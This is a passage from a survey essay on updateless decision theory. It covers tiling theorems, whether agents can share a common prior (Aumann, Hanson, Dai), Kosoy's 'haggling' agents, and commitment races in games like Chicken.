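The critic's objection to Eventual Learning, that an agent which departs from UDT would want to rewrite itself, applies to these proposals too, but it is sound only if UDT itself tiles. Demski and colleagues find their 2025 theorem about agents that select a whole policy at once unsatisfying, because such an agent decides everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later self. Realistic agents do more reasoning when they face a new situation. A useful theorem should therefore show that an agent can trust choices it can't yet predict, just as one can trust a chess champion to play well without knowing their moves in advance.

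Dai's first version of UDT, which picks one action at a time, suits this purpose better but can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent presses a red or green button, forgets its choice and presses again. It receives $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it treats the two choices as independent, it presses red whenever it thinks the other choice has less than a one in three chance of being green. Such an agent would want to rewrite itself to choose whole policies, so a tiling theorem has to rule these cases out.

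The main theorem makes five assumptions about an agent that chooses one action at a time:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to one other observation, and can't install further self-modifications.
- Forcing yourself to take action *a* later is worth exactly as much as making the same outward move now and taking *a* later anyway.
- The agent expects its later choice of the best action to achieve at least as much as any particular action it could name.
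- The agent is certain that its best later action, considered alone, will still be best when combined with the best ordinary action now.
- The agent is certain that it will choose its later actions by UDT.

In the proof, the second assumption implies that a self-modification is worth no more than some pair of ordinary actions, one now and one later. The best such pair is worth no more than acting well now and leaving the later choice to UDT. The agent already expects to do that, so it gains nothing by modifying itself.

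Demski and colleagues think the third assumption is too strong. It resembles knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also call the limits on self-modification severe, though they think learning agents will always need some. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

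### Making changes of belief into observations

The theorem also needs a coherent prior, which a reasoner that is still working out mathematics doesn't have. Demski and colleagues sketch a possible remedy, starting from logical induction. A logical inductor's whole set of beliefs changes as it thinks, so they propose policies that assign an action to each complete set of beliefs. To evaluate such a policy, the agent needs probabilities for those sets. But on any given day a logical inductor prices only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices would be much longer than any sentence it has priced. This is a precise form of Demski's worry that an agent may be too small to represent its better-informed successor.

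In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed a modification called Bayesian Logical Induction. It separates the "small" sentences that traders buy and sell from the "large" ones they haven't reached. Eisenstat leaves the small prices alone, apart from some rounding, and sets the large ones so that each day's change of belief counts as conditioning on the next day's price list. If Q is the list that actually appears on day n + 1, then

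P_{n+1}(φ) = P_n(φ | the list on day n + 1 is Q).

Today's price for φ must also equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by today's probabilities for the possible lists. The construction thus turns logical induction's irregular changes into ordinary Bayesian updates, which a UDT agent could in principle plan for.

These conditions alone don't make the plans sensible. A reasoner could satisfy them by being certain that its prices would never change, and it would then give every real change probability zero. Demski and colleagues therefore look for further conditions. Soto suggested that a reasoner that believes every number has some property should believe just as strongly that any particular number has it, even when the sentence about that number is long. They conjecture that conditions of this kind will allow UDT to work under uncertainty about mathematics and yield a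 more realistic tiling theorem. Soto and Demski had tried earlier, but they didn't consider the resulting version of UDT very good, and they didn't get a tiling theorem.

### Choices with different correlations

A commenter on Demski's 2024 essay thought that UDT probably doesn't tile. The argument concerns updateless agents that judge an action partly by what it indicates about other agents' choices. If such an agent decides today how its successor will act, that decision may be evidence about different things than the successor's own later decision would be. For example, a human who programs an AI to take some action is probably most like other humans and other evolved species, while a superintelligence deciding whether to take that action a thousand years later is probably most like other superintelligences.

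Suppose that cooperating with a distant superintelligence loses 1 unit of value and that its cooperation gains 3. Under the agent's prior, the successor's choice to cooperate raises the chance that the superintelligence cooperates by 80 percentage points, so the choice has an expected value of 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4. The earlier decision to build a cooperative successor raises that chance by only 10 points, so it has an expected value of 0.1 × 3 − 1 = −0.7. The earlier agent would therefore build a successor that refuses to cooperate, although a successor left to follow UDT would cooperate.

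This example violates the second assumption in the 2025 theorem, because forcing an action in advance isn't worth the same as taking it later. Demski had replied to the commenter that any tiling result must assume that the world responds to an agent's policy and not to how the agent arrives at it. The commenter agreed that this would probably defeat the counterexample but thought it was a big assumption to make in practice. Macé and colleagues identify the same issue for open-minded agents, which might want to become closed-minded if others treated the two kinds of agent differently, all else being equal. They suggest that an agent might also want to become closed-minded because revision takes too much computation or might lead to beliefs or preferences the agent doesn't currently endorse.

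Whether the assumption holds depends on the correlations in the agent's prior, so a tiling theorem of this kind is partly a condition on that prior. Demski treats such assumptions as sanity checks. He would count it as a success if UDT failed to tile without them but still chose its successor reasonably. He would prefer a more general theory that tiles under weaker assumptions, but he expects even that theory to need an assumption that excludes the commenter's example.

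## Whether different agents could hold the same prior, 1976 to 2026

An agent that builds a successor can pass its prior on to it, but agents with separate origins may start with different priors. Two such agents can follow UDT correctly, see the same things, and still disagree forever about which policy is best. A theory of good reasoning that gave every agent the same prior would prevent this disagreement. Economists were arguing about whether rational agents must have a common prior long before anyone proposed UDT.

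### The common prior in economics

In the late 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi held that when rational players of a game have different opinions, they must have received different information. Huttegger's *Superconditioning* (2024) explains how this helped game theorists with the many games in which players don't know who their opponents are or what those opponents want. Harsanyi proved that if and only if the players have a common prior, such a game is equivalent to a much simpler one in which nature first assigns each player a type.

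Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their updated probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal. This holds even if the two people have seen quite different evidence. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Suppose it were common knowledge that Alice gives rain a probability of 70% and Bob gives it 40%. Let K be the set of worlds that their common knowledge leaves open. In every world in K, Alice gives rain 70% whatever her private evidence, since otherwise her figure wouldn't be common knowledge. Her prior probability of rain given K is the average of these figures over everything she might have seen, so it is also 70%. By the same reasoning, Bob's is 40%. This is possible only if Alice and Bob have different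 priors.

Critics use the theorem to argue against common priors. Apparently rational people disagree openly, and still disagree after hearing each other out, so perhaps they never had the same prior.

For UDT, the premise of Aumann's theorem, that agents share a prior, matters more than its conclusion. Updateful agents that share a prior may still act differently until they pool their evidence. Updateless agents that share a prior assign the same probabilities to the results of every policy, whatever each has seen. If they also want the same things, they agree about which policy is best. But Aumann assumes the common prior without arguing for it.

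Huttegger gives an exact test of whether people's beliefs could have come from a common prior. Suppose Alice will give rain a probability of 20% or 50%, depending on what she learns, and Bob will give it 40% or 90%. A prior must be a weighted average of the beliefs it can lead to, so Alice's prior lies between 20% and 50% and Bob's between 40% and 90%. Both could have started at 45%. If Bob's possible figures were 60% and 90%, the ranges wouldn't overlap. Someone could then offer a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price of 55 cents, and be certain in advance that Bob would want to buy it and Alice would want to sell it, whereas no such bet exists when people share a prior.

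This test doesn't supply a prior for UDT, because an updateless agent acts on the prior it actually has and the test doesn't identify that prior. In the first case, any starting point from 40% to 50% would work, and nothing guarantees that Alice and Bob started from the same one.

### Beliefs about where a prior came from

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, tries to justify the common prior by considering how people came to have the priors they do. He gives each agent a "pre-prior", which assigns probabilities to the priors it might have had as well as to ordinary events. If q is the agent's pre-prior and p is any prior it might have had, he requires that

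q(E | the agent's prior is p) = p(E)

for every ordinary event E. Hanson calls an agent that meets this condition pre-rational. Such an agent treats the fact that it has a particular prior as evidence. From the standpoint of the pre-prior, learning "my prior is p" should lead to exactly the beliefs that p contains.

Hanson's example is a gene for optimism. Suppose a sister inherits it and thinks a new business has a 60% chance of success, while her brother inherits a gene for pessimism and puts the chance at 40%. By Mendel's rules of inheritance, chance decided who got which gene, independently of the business's prospects. If the sister accepts this, her pre-prior gives the business the same chance of success whichever gene she has. To be pre-rational, she must therefore have the same prior that she would have had with her brother's gene. The same is true of her brother, so they can't stay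 at 60% and 40%.

To keep an unusual prior and still be pre-rational, an agent must believe that its own prior would have been different only in situations where the relevant chances were different, and that variations in other agents' priors have no such connection to the facts. Hanson argues that people have no basis for trusting their own prior over anyone else's unless they have some reason to think the process that produced it was substantially better at tracking truth. He restated the argument about twelve years later in a blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. Its title is stronger than the original result, which applies only to agents that agree enough about the origins of their priors.

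For an updateless agent, Hanson's condition would be a reason to replace the prior, whereas ordinary evidence about the prior's origins would not. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality*, an entry on LessWrong, describes an AI with a drunk programmer. The AI's prior includes an optimism setting that runs from −100, where it expects disaster everywhere, to +100, where it expects heaven. By Hanson's argument, an AI that learns how it got its setting should adopt beliefs that it would share with the other versions of itself the programmer might have made.

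### A robot with a random prior

Wei Dai tested the condition on a simpler robot, whose prior covers the toss of a single coin, A. Before building it, the programmer tosses another coin, B. If B lands heads, the robot gets an optimistic prior that gives A a 60% chance of landing heads, and if B lands tails, it gets a pessimistic prior that gives A a 40% chance. The programmer tells the robot all this and insists that the two coins are unrelated.

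Suppose the robot is optimistic. It believes that A has a 60% chance of landing heads, and that B made no difference to this.

| Prior the robot might have had | Chance of heads required by Hanson's condition | Chance of heads the optimistic robot believes in |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 60% | 60% |
| Pessimistic | 40% | 60% |

The second row breaks the condition. A pre-prior can satisfy both rows only if it makes A depend on B, but the robot knows that the coins are independent. The robot's beliefs are still consistent with the laws of probability.

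Hanson first suggested that an agent in this position should change its prior to whatever the condition requires. Dai pointed out that the robot would still keep its prior, because it considers its actual prior correct and faults only the prior it would have had if B had landed the other way. A pessimistic robot would reason in the same way and keep its pessimism. The condition shows that something is wrong with the pair of possible robots, but it gives neither of them a reason to change its prior.

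Dai's tentative solution borrows from UDT. The two possible robots are so alike that each can infer the other would have moved to 50% if it did so itself. This inference works only for 50%, because any other figure would favour one of them. For illustration, suppose the robot measures error by the square of the distance from the correct probability and gives equal weight to both results of B. The optimistic robot thinks that its own error is zero and the pessimist's is 0.2² = 0.04, an average of 0.02. If both moved to 50%, each would have an error of 0.1² = 0.01, half the previous average. The pessimist would calculate the same gain. Dai wasn't sure that the robots needed to change their priors at all, since UDT already lets possible selves cooperate through their choice of policy.

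The solution depends on the symmetry between the robots. Two agents with different designers and histories usually can't infer that each will move if the other does, and they have no obvious midpoint to move to.

Dai also asked why the argument should apply only to beliefs. People get their values from genes and upbringing too, so if an agent should treat its prior as information about its origins, perhaps it should do the same with its utility function. Everyone would then have much the same values, which Dai took to be absurd. Hanson answered that beliefs are about the world and values are about the person, so people in the same world can reasonably have different values. This distinction is natural, but a UDT agent's behaviour doesn't reveal it. And if the prior's weights are degrees of caring, as Dai viewed them in 2009, Hanson's answer would also allow priors to differ.

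In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Demski (2018) partly agrees with each of them. He retells the robot's story with probabilities of two thirds and one third, and agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot's position even though it violates no laws of probability. He also defends Hanson against the charge that pre-rationality requires people to regard their creator as rational. On Demski's reading, people who learn that a genetic lottery made them optimistic should adjust towards the average of their species, and only then treat the other influences on their beliefs as sound.

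Demski's sympathy comes partly from a case in which the adjustment seems obviously right. Cosmic rays occasionally overwrite some of a robot's beliefs by altering its memory. A designer could choose the robot's original probabilities so that, when it finds evidence that a ray has hit a particular memory cell, it repairs the damage. This resembles an update towards pre-rationality, but it works because the designer planned for it, and Demski has no general account of which priors would lead an agent to make such repairs. He also doubts that an agent without a pre-prior would find a condition on pre-priors persuasive.

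Hanson replied that he was adding one constraint to a slowly growing list, and that a method for becoming fully rational from any starting point was too much to ask. Demski accepted this for the time being. He compared the paper to John Nash's original definition of equilibrium in games, which came without an explanation of how players would reach one. But he would count it against the condition if nobody could ever explain how agents become pre-rational.

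One reader saw no reason to trust the species average over their own prior, and called "species" an arbitrary category. Demski thought Hanson might concede that the argument doesn't extend to aliens. This limits the argument's use for UDT. Siblings can regard their differences as the result of a fair lottery, but agents with unrelated origins may have no lottery in common, and they can disagree about which origin was better at producing accurate priors.

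### Agreement up to a constant

Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, lists problems that had remained open since he proposed the theory, several of which concern agents that interact. The comments contain a long exchange with Vanessa Kosoy, who thinks that the search for a unique prior is a mistake. She expects a theory of reasoning to determine a prior only up to a constant factor. Two priors μ and ν are equivalent in her sense if, for some positive number C,

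μ ≤ Cν and ν ≤ Cμ

for everything they assign probabilities to. The theory would pick out a class of equivalent priors, with no single correct member. Solomonoff's universal prior already has this character, because it depends on the choice of universal machine.

Kosoy gives an evolutionary reason not to expect more. Agents are likely to flourish in universes drawn from their own prior. The more weight an agent's prior gives to an environment, the better the agent will do there. Because the weights must add up to 1, a prior can give more weight to one environment only by giving less to others, so no prior is best in every universe.

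Someone designing an AI would still have to pick a prior. Kosoy suggests having the AI learn its user's prior, but the AI would need its own prior to start learning. She would base that one on some intuitively appealing measure of how long a hypothesis takes to describe, such as its length in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. She claims that different reasonable measures will lead to similar results.

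Dai had already said he would find it "pretty unsatisfying" if the choice of prior turned out to be subjective or arbitrary. Kosoy asked what was missing from her picture. A fair answer is that she explains why no prior can be best everywhere, but an agent has to act in one place. Calling some measures of length "reasonable" is a judgment about priors, and her theory relies on intuition for it.

Her claim about similar results is most plausible for agents that update. A constant factor in the prior matters less as evidence accumulates, and it has little effect on standards of long-run performance, like the no-regret criterion of her own Formal Computational Realism. But it may always affect an updateless agent's decisions. For example, suppose that paying in the counterfactual mugging is worthwhile only if the prior odds of tails to heads are below 100 to 1. An agent that starts with odds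 of 1 to 1 would pay, while one that starts with odds of 500 to 1 would refuse.

| | Odds of 1 to 1 | Odds of 500 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of heads | 1/2 | 1/501 |
| Expected value of paying | +$4,950 | about −$80 |
| Best policy | Pay | Refuse |

The two priors never differ by more than a factor of about 251, so they are equivalent by Kosoy's definition, but the agents follow opposite policies. Neither changes its mind even if both watch the coin land tails and share every other fact they know about it.

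Shared evidence brings the beliefs of updateful agents closer together. For example, one agent might start with odds of 1 to 1 on a hypothesis and another with odds of 500 to 1 against it. If both then see the same 20 independent observations, each twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, the first agent will give odds of about a million to one in its favour and the second about 2,100 to one. Their odds still differ by a factor of 500, but both agents are now more than 99.9% sure, and they will make the same choice in almost any practical decision.

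A prior of 500 to 1 would be unreasonable for an ordinary coin, but changing the universal machine can shift the odds by that much between hypotheses less similar than heads and tails. Updateless agents need priors close enough to fall on the same side of every threshold that matters, and equivalence up to a constant doesn't ensure this.

### A rock that always goes straight

Kosoy also makes an argument about decision theories as a whole, using the game of Chicken. The payoffs below are illustrative.

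| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 2 | 1 |
| You go straight | 3 | −10 |

If the other driver is replaced with a rock that always goes straight, any sane decision theory will swerve, since swerving gets 1 and going straight gets −10. If some ideal theory, X, led to a unique outcome in every game, then two players using X would be identical, and the outcome would have to treat them alike. They might both swerve, or use a shared coin to decide who goes straight. Their payoffs never add up to more than 4, so each could expect at most 2. A rock playing against X would get 3, which is more than X can expect against itself. Kosoy concludes that no theory can be best in all situations, so it is no defect in her theory that different priors lead to different outcomes.

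The argument holds only if the rock is a real rock, which would go straight whatever anyone's policy was. But an updateless agent might refuse to reward an opponent that had made itself like a rock because it expected X to swerve.

Kosoy was responding to a puzzle in Dai's post about the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Dai's puzzle, most of a population follows UDT and a few members follow causal decision theory. They play once in random pairs, without knowing which theory their partner follows. The UDT agents cooperate because they expect most of their partners to reason as they do. The causal agents defect and score higher, so they have no reason to become more like UDT agents. Dai didn't think the rock resolved this puzzle, because a rock has no decision theory that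 it could consider changing.

Dai's distinction is fair, but the rock still rules out justifying a prior by showing that the agent using it does best against every opponent. But everyone might do well if everyone used the same prior, since identical players of X get 2 each and never crash.

### Lowering demands

Kosoy's own account of how such agents would settle a conflict has the working title "infra-Bayesian haggling". In infra-Bayesian theory, a hypothesis can leave some matters open, and the agent judges a policy by the worst result the hypothesis allows. A haggling agent begins with its most optimistic hypotheses, the ones that would let it guarantee the highest payoff. When these fail, it moves on to less optimistic ones. Among several agents, this amounts to bargaining:

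1. Each agent tries to get its best possible payoff in the game.
2. As its attempts fail, it gradually lowers its demand.
3. When the demands of some group of agents become compatible with what the group can guarantee, its members settle on a joint strategy.
4. The remaining agents go on lowering their demands until another group forms.

The pace depends partly on an agent's prior, because the prior affects how many hypotheses the agent has to rule out at each level. It also depends on how heavily the agent discounts the future, and perhaps on other features of its learning algorithm.

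A difference in priors can give one agent more bargaining power than the other. In the game of Chicken above, both agents start by demanding 3, which they can't both get. If they lower their demands at the same pace, they can settle at 2 each. If one is much slower, the other may come down to 1, the payoff it can guarantee by swerving, while the slower agent still demands 3. The slower agent then goes straight and gets 3.

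Kosoy first claimed that such agents converge to efficient outcomes, ones that can't be improved for one agent without making another worse off. While answering Dai's questions, she realised that some of her claims were wrong and replaced them with weaker ones, apologising for sharing a half-baked idea.

| Game | Result of haggling |
|---|---|
| Any game | Each agent gets at least the payoff it could guarantee on its own |
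| A game with a single efficient payoff, the best for everyone | The agents reach it |
| Two agents with similar paces | An efficient outcome |
| Two agents with very different paces | Sometimes an inefficient outcome, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma |
| Three or more agents | Sometimes an inefficient outcome, even if the agents are identical |

With three or more agents, chance can determine which of several groups forms. In the three-player version of Dai's prisoner's dilemma, identical agents always cooperate. If two agents lower their demands together and the third lowers its demands very slowly, the two cooperate and the third defects. If all three lower their demands at very different rates, all may defect.

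These claims also require the agents to know the rules of the game before they start, or at least to learn them much faster than they learn about each other. Kosoy had examples of learning algorithms that haggle, but had not yet found the natural conditions an algorithm must meet to do so.

An agent that could choose its own pace would want to be slow enough to win most of the gains but quick enough to reach an agreement. Kosoy observes that if every agent can choose, the choice resembles another game of Chicken. Bargaining hard corresponds to going straight, and bargaining softly to swerving. The agents therefore need some way to settle the choice of pace, and the theory's answer again depends on how they were set up. Dai found this part of the discussion plausible if the mathematics worked out. He was still reluctant to give up the idea that UDT was a wrong turn, because in his experience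 an approach that looks close to solving a philosophical problem tends to reveal new ones.

### Incompatible commitments

Martín Soto argues that updateless agents with different priors could make commitments that can't all be kept. Agents that commit early may not have time to find out that their demands conflict, as they would if they haggled.

A cautious strategy for Chicken is to find out what the other player is doing and go straight only if they swerve. This avoids a crash, but an opponent who knows about the strategy will go straight, forcing the cautious player to swerve. If the cautious player had instead committed to going straight, the opponent might have swerved out of fear. Each player therefore has a reason to commit before learning what the other will do. Daniel Kokotajlo calls this situation a commitment race.

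Thinking can be as dangerous as looking, because a player that reasons carefully about its opponent may work out that the opponent is going to go straight, and then it will want to swerve. So a player may decide to commit before it has thought very much, relying on whatever its prior is at that point.

The payoffs used above show what this can lead to. Suppose a player believes that the other will swerve with probability p, whatever the player itself does. Going straight is worth 3p − 10(1 − p), and swerving is worth 2p + (1 − p). Going straight is better when

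13p − 10 > p + 1,

which is to say when p is above 11/12, or about 92%. Let two players each put the probability at 95%. Each expects 2.35 from going straight and 1.95 from swerving, so both commit to going straight. They crash, and each gets −10. Neither has made a mistake by the standards of its own prior, but both priors were badly wrong.

Sharing a prior wouldn't necessarily prevent a crash, since the prior could give each player a 95% chance of swerving. It would also have to connect their choices. Suppose it assigns probability s to the other player making the same choice, whichever option a player takes. Going straight is then worth 3 − 13s and swerving is worth 1 + s, so swerving is better when s is above 1/7. For two players who knew they reasoned alike, s would easily exceed this. A common prior therefore prevents the crash only if it includes sensible beliefs about how the players'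 decisions are related, and those beliefs have been the hardest part of the prior to derive from theories of mathematical uncertainty.

One reader doubted that updateless agents could race to commit first, because what an algorithm will decide is already a mathematical fact, so neither player decides first, however long each takes to discover its own decision. Soto agreed but replied that the players don't know these facts while they are still thinking. A player that expects the other to simulate it, even roughly, can believe that an early commitment will affect what the other does.

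Another commenter under Dai's post proposed a way for agents to agree before they know how they differ. Suppose an agent has just woken up with its utility function in a sealed envelope. Before opening the envelope or looking at the world, it could commit to cooperating with everyone who is ever in the same position. This would probably raise total utility, and so the agent's own expected utility. But to calculate this, the agent needs some beliefs, including about who else wakes up in this way and whether they will reason as it does. Agents with different priors could therefore disagree about the terms even before looking at the world. For this reason, Soto doubts that superintelligent AIs would all place themselves behind the same veil of ignorance.

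### Whether intelligence would solve the problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to coordinate well. Soto has found no convincing argument that superintelligent AIs would converge on beliefs, or on ideas of fairness, that let them do so. He thinks coordination is more like beating a copy of oneself at the board game Go than like beating a human. Beating a human gets easier as a player becomes more capable, but beating a copy doesn't, because the copy improves at the same rate. More intelligent agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share. Soto regards the hope that the cooperative methods improve faster as an additional assumption.

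A more intelligent agent would also eventually have better beliefs, but Soto worries that it may have made its commitments before then, when its prior still contained arbitrary opinions about the other players. He concedes that such priors may be uncommon, and that agents may notice early that most thinking about others is safe. He also considers whether competition would remove reckless agents. Committing to go straight wins a lot if others are timid and loses a lot if they aren't, so more cautious, updateful agents might survive longer. But others might exploit those agents until they had lost most of their resources, and he doesn't know which effect would be larger.

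The most developed reply came from a commenter who thought that agents should design their decision procedures so that true information about others never harms them. An agent first looks for a joint plan that is good for everyone and carries out its part if it is confident that the others will do the same. If the other player refuses, the agent chooses a response that leaves that player with slightly less than the fair plan would have given them, rather than simply making the best of the situation.

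In the example of Chicken, a fair plan gives each player 2. Suppose the agent discovers that its opponent has committed itself to going straight. If the agent also goes straight with probability r, the opponent expects

3(1 − r) − 10r = 3 − 13r,

which is less than 2 if r is above 1/13, or about 8%. The agent can therefore swerve more than nine times in ten and still make the commitment unprofitable. This is costly, because it lowers the agent's own expected payoff from 1 to about 0.15. But an opponent that foresees the response gains nothing by committing, so the agent has no reason to avoid learning about commitments, and no reason to race.

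Soto answered that a procedure can have this property only if it never benefits from making commitments. He is fairly sure that only complete updatelessness achieves this, and a completely updateless agent is stuck with the errors in its prior. He also questioned why the opponent should give way. The opponent might have a different idea of fairness and a policy of punishing anyone whose idea is too far from its own. Suppose it believes it deserves to go straight three times out of four, for an average payoff of 2.5 to the agent's 1.5. Each player would then see the other as the aggressor and sometimes go straight to punish it. Whether the agent adopts the procedure depends on how likely it thinks such opponents are, and so on its prior.

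The commenter accepted Soto's distinction between solving the problem for a particular prior and solving it for all priors. Soto allows that a procedure of this kind might work almost perfectly for agents whose priors resemble ours, if those priors make most information about others safe to learn. But he objects to the claim that it would work whatever prior the agents began with.

Another reader, much like Kosoy, preferred agents that update on calculations but not on observations. Such agents would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so a commitment race between them would end. They would lose money in a counterlogical mugging, but the reader didn't expect to meet many of those. Soto replied that an agent could safely adopt this rule only if it was confident that the others had adopted it too. An agent that expected the others to think before acting could still gain by committing first.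 He didn't think it very likely that all the others would forgo this advantage, since agents with different priors might commit before their beliefs converged.
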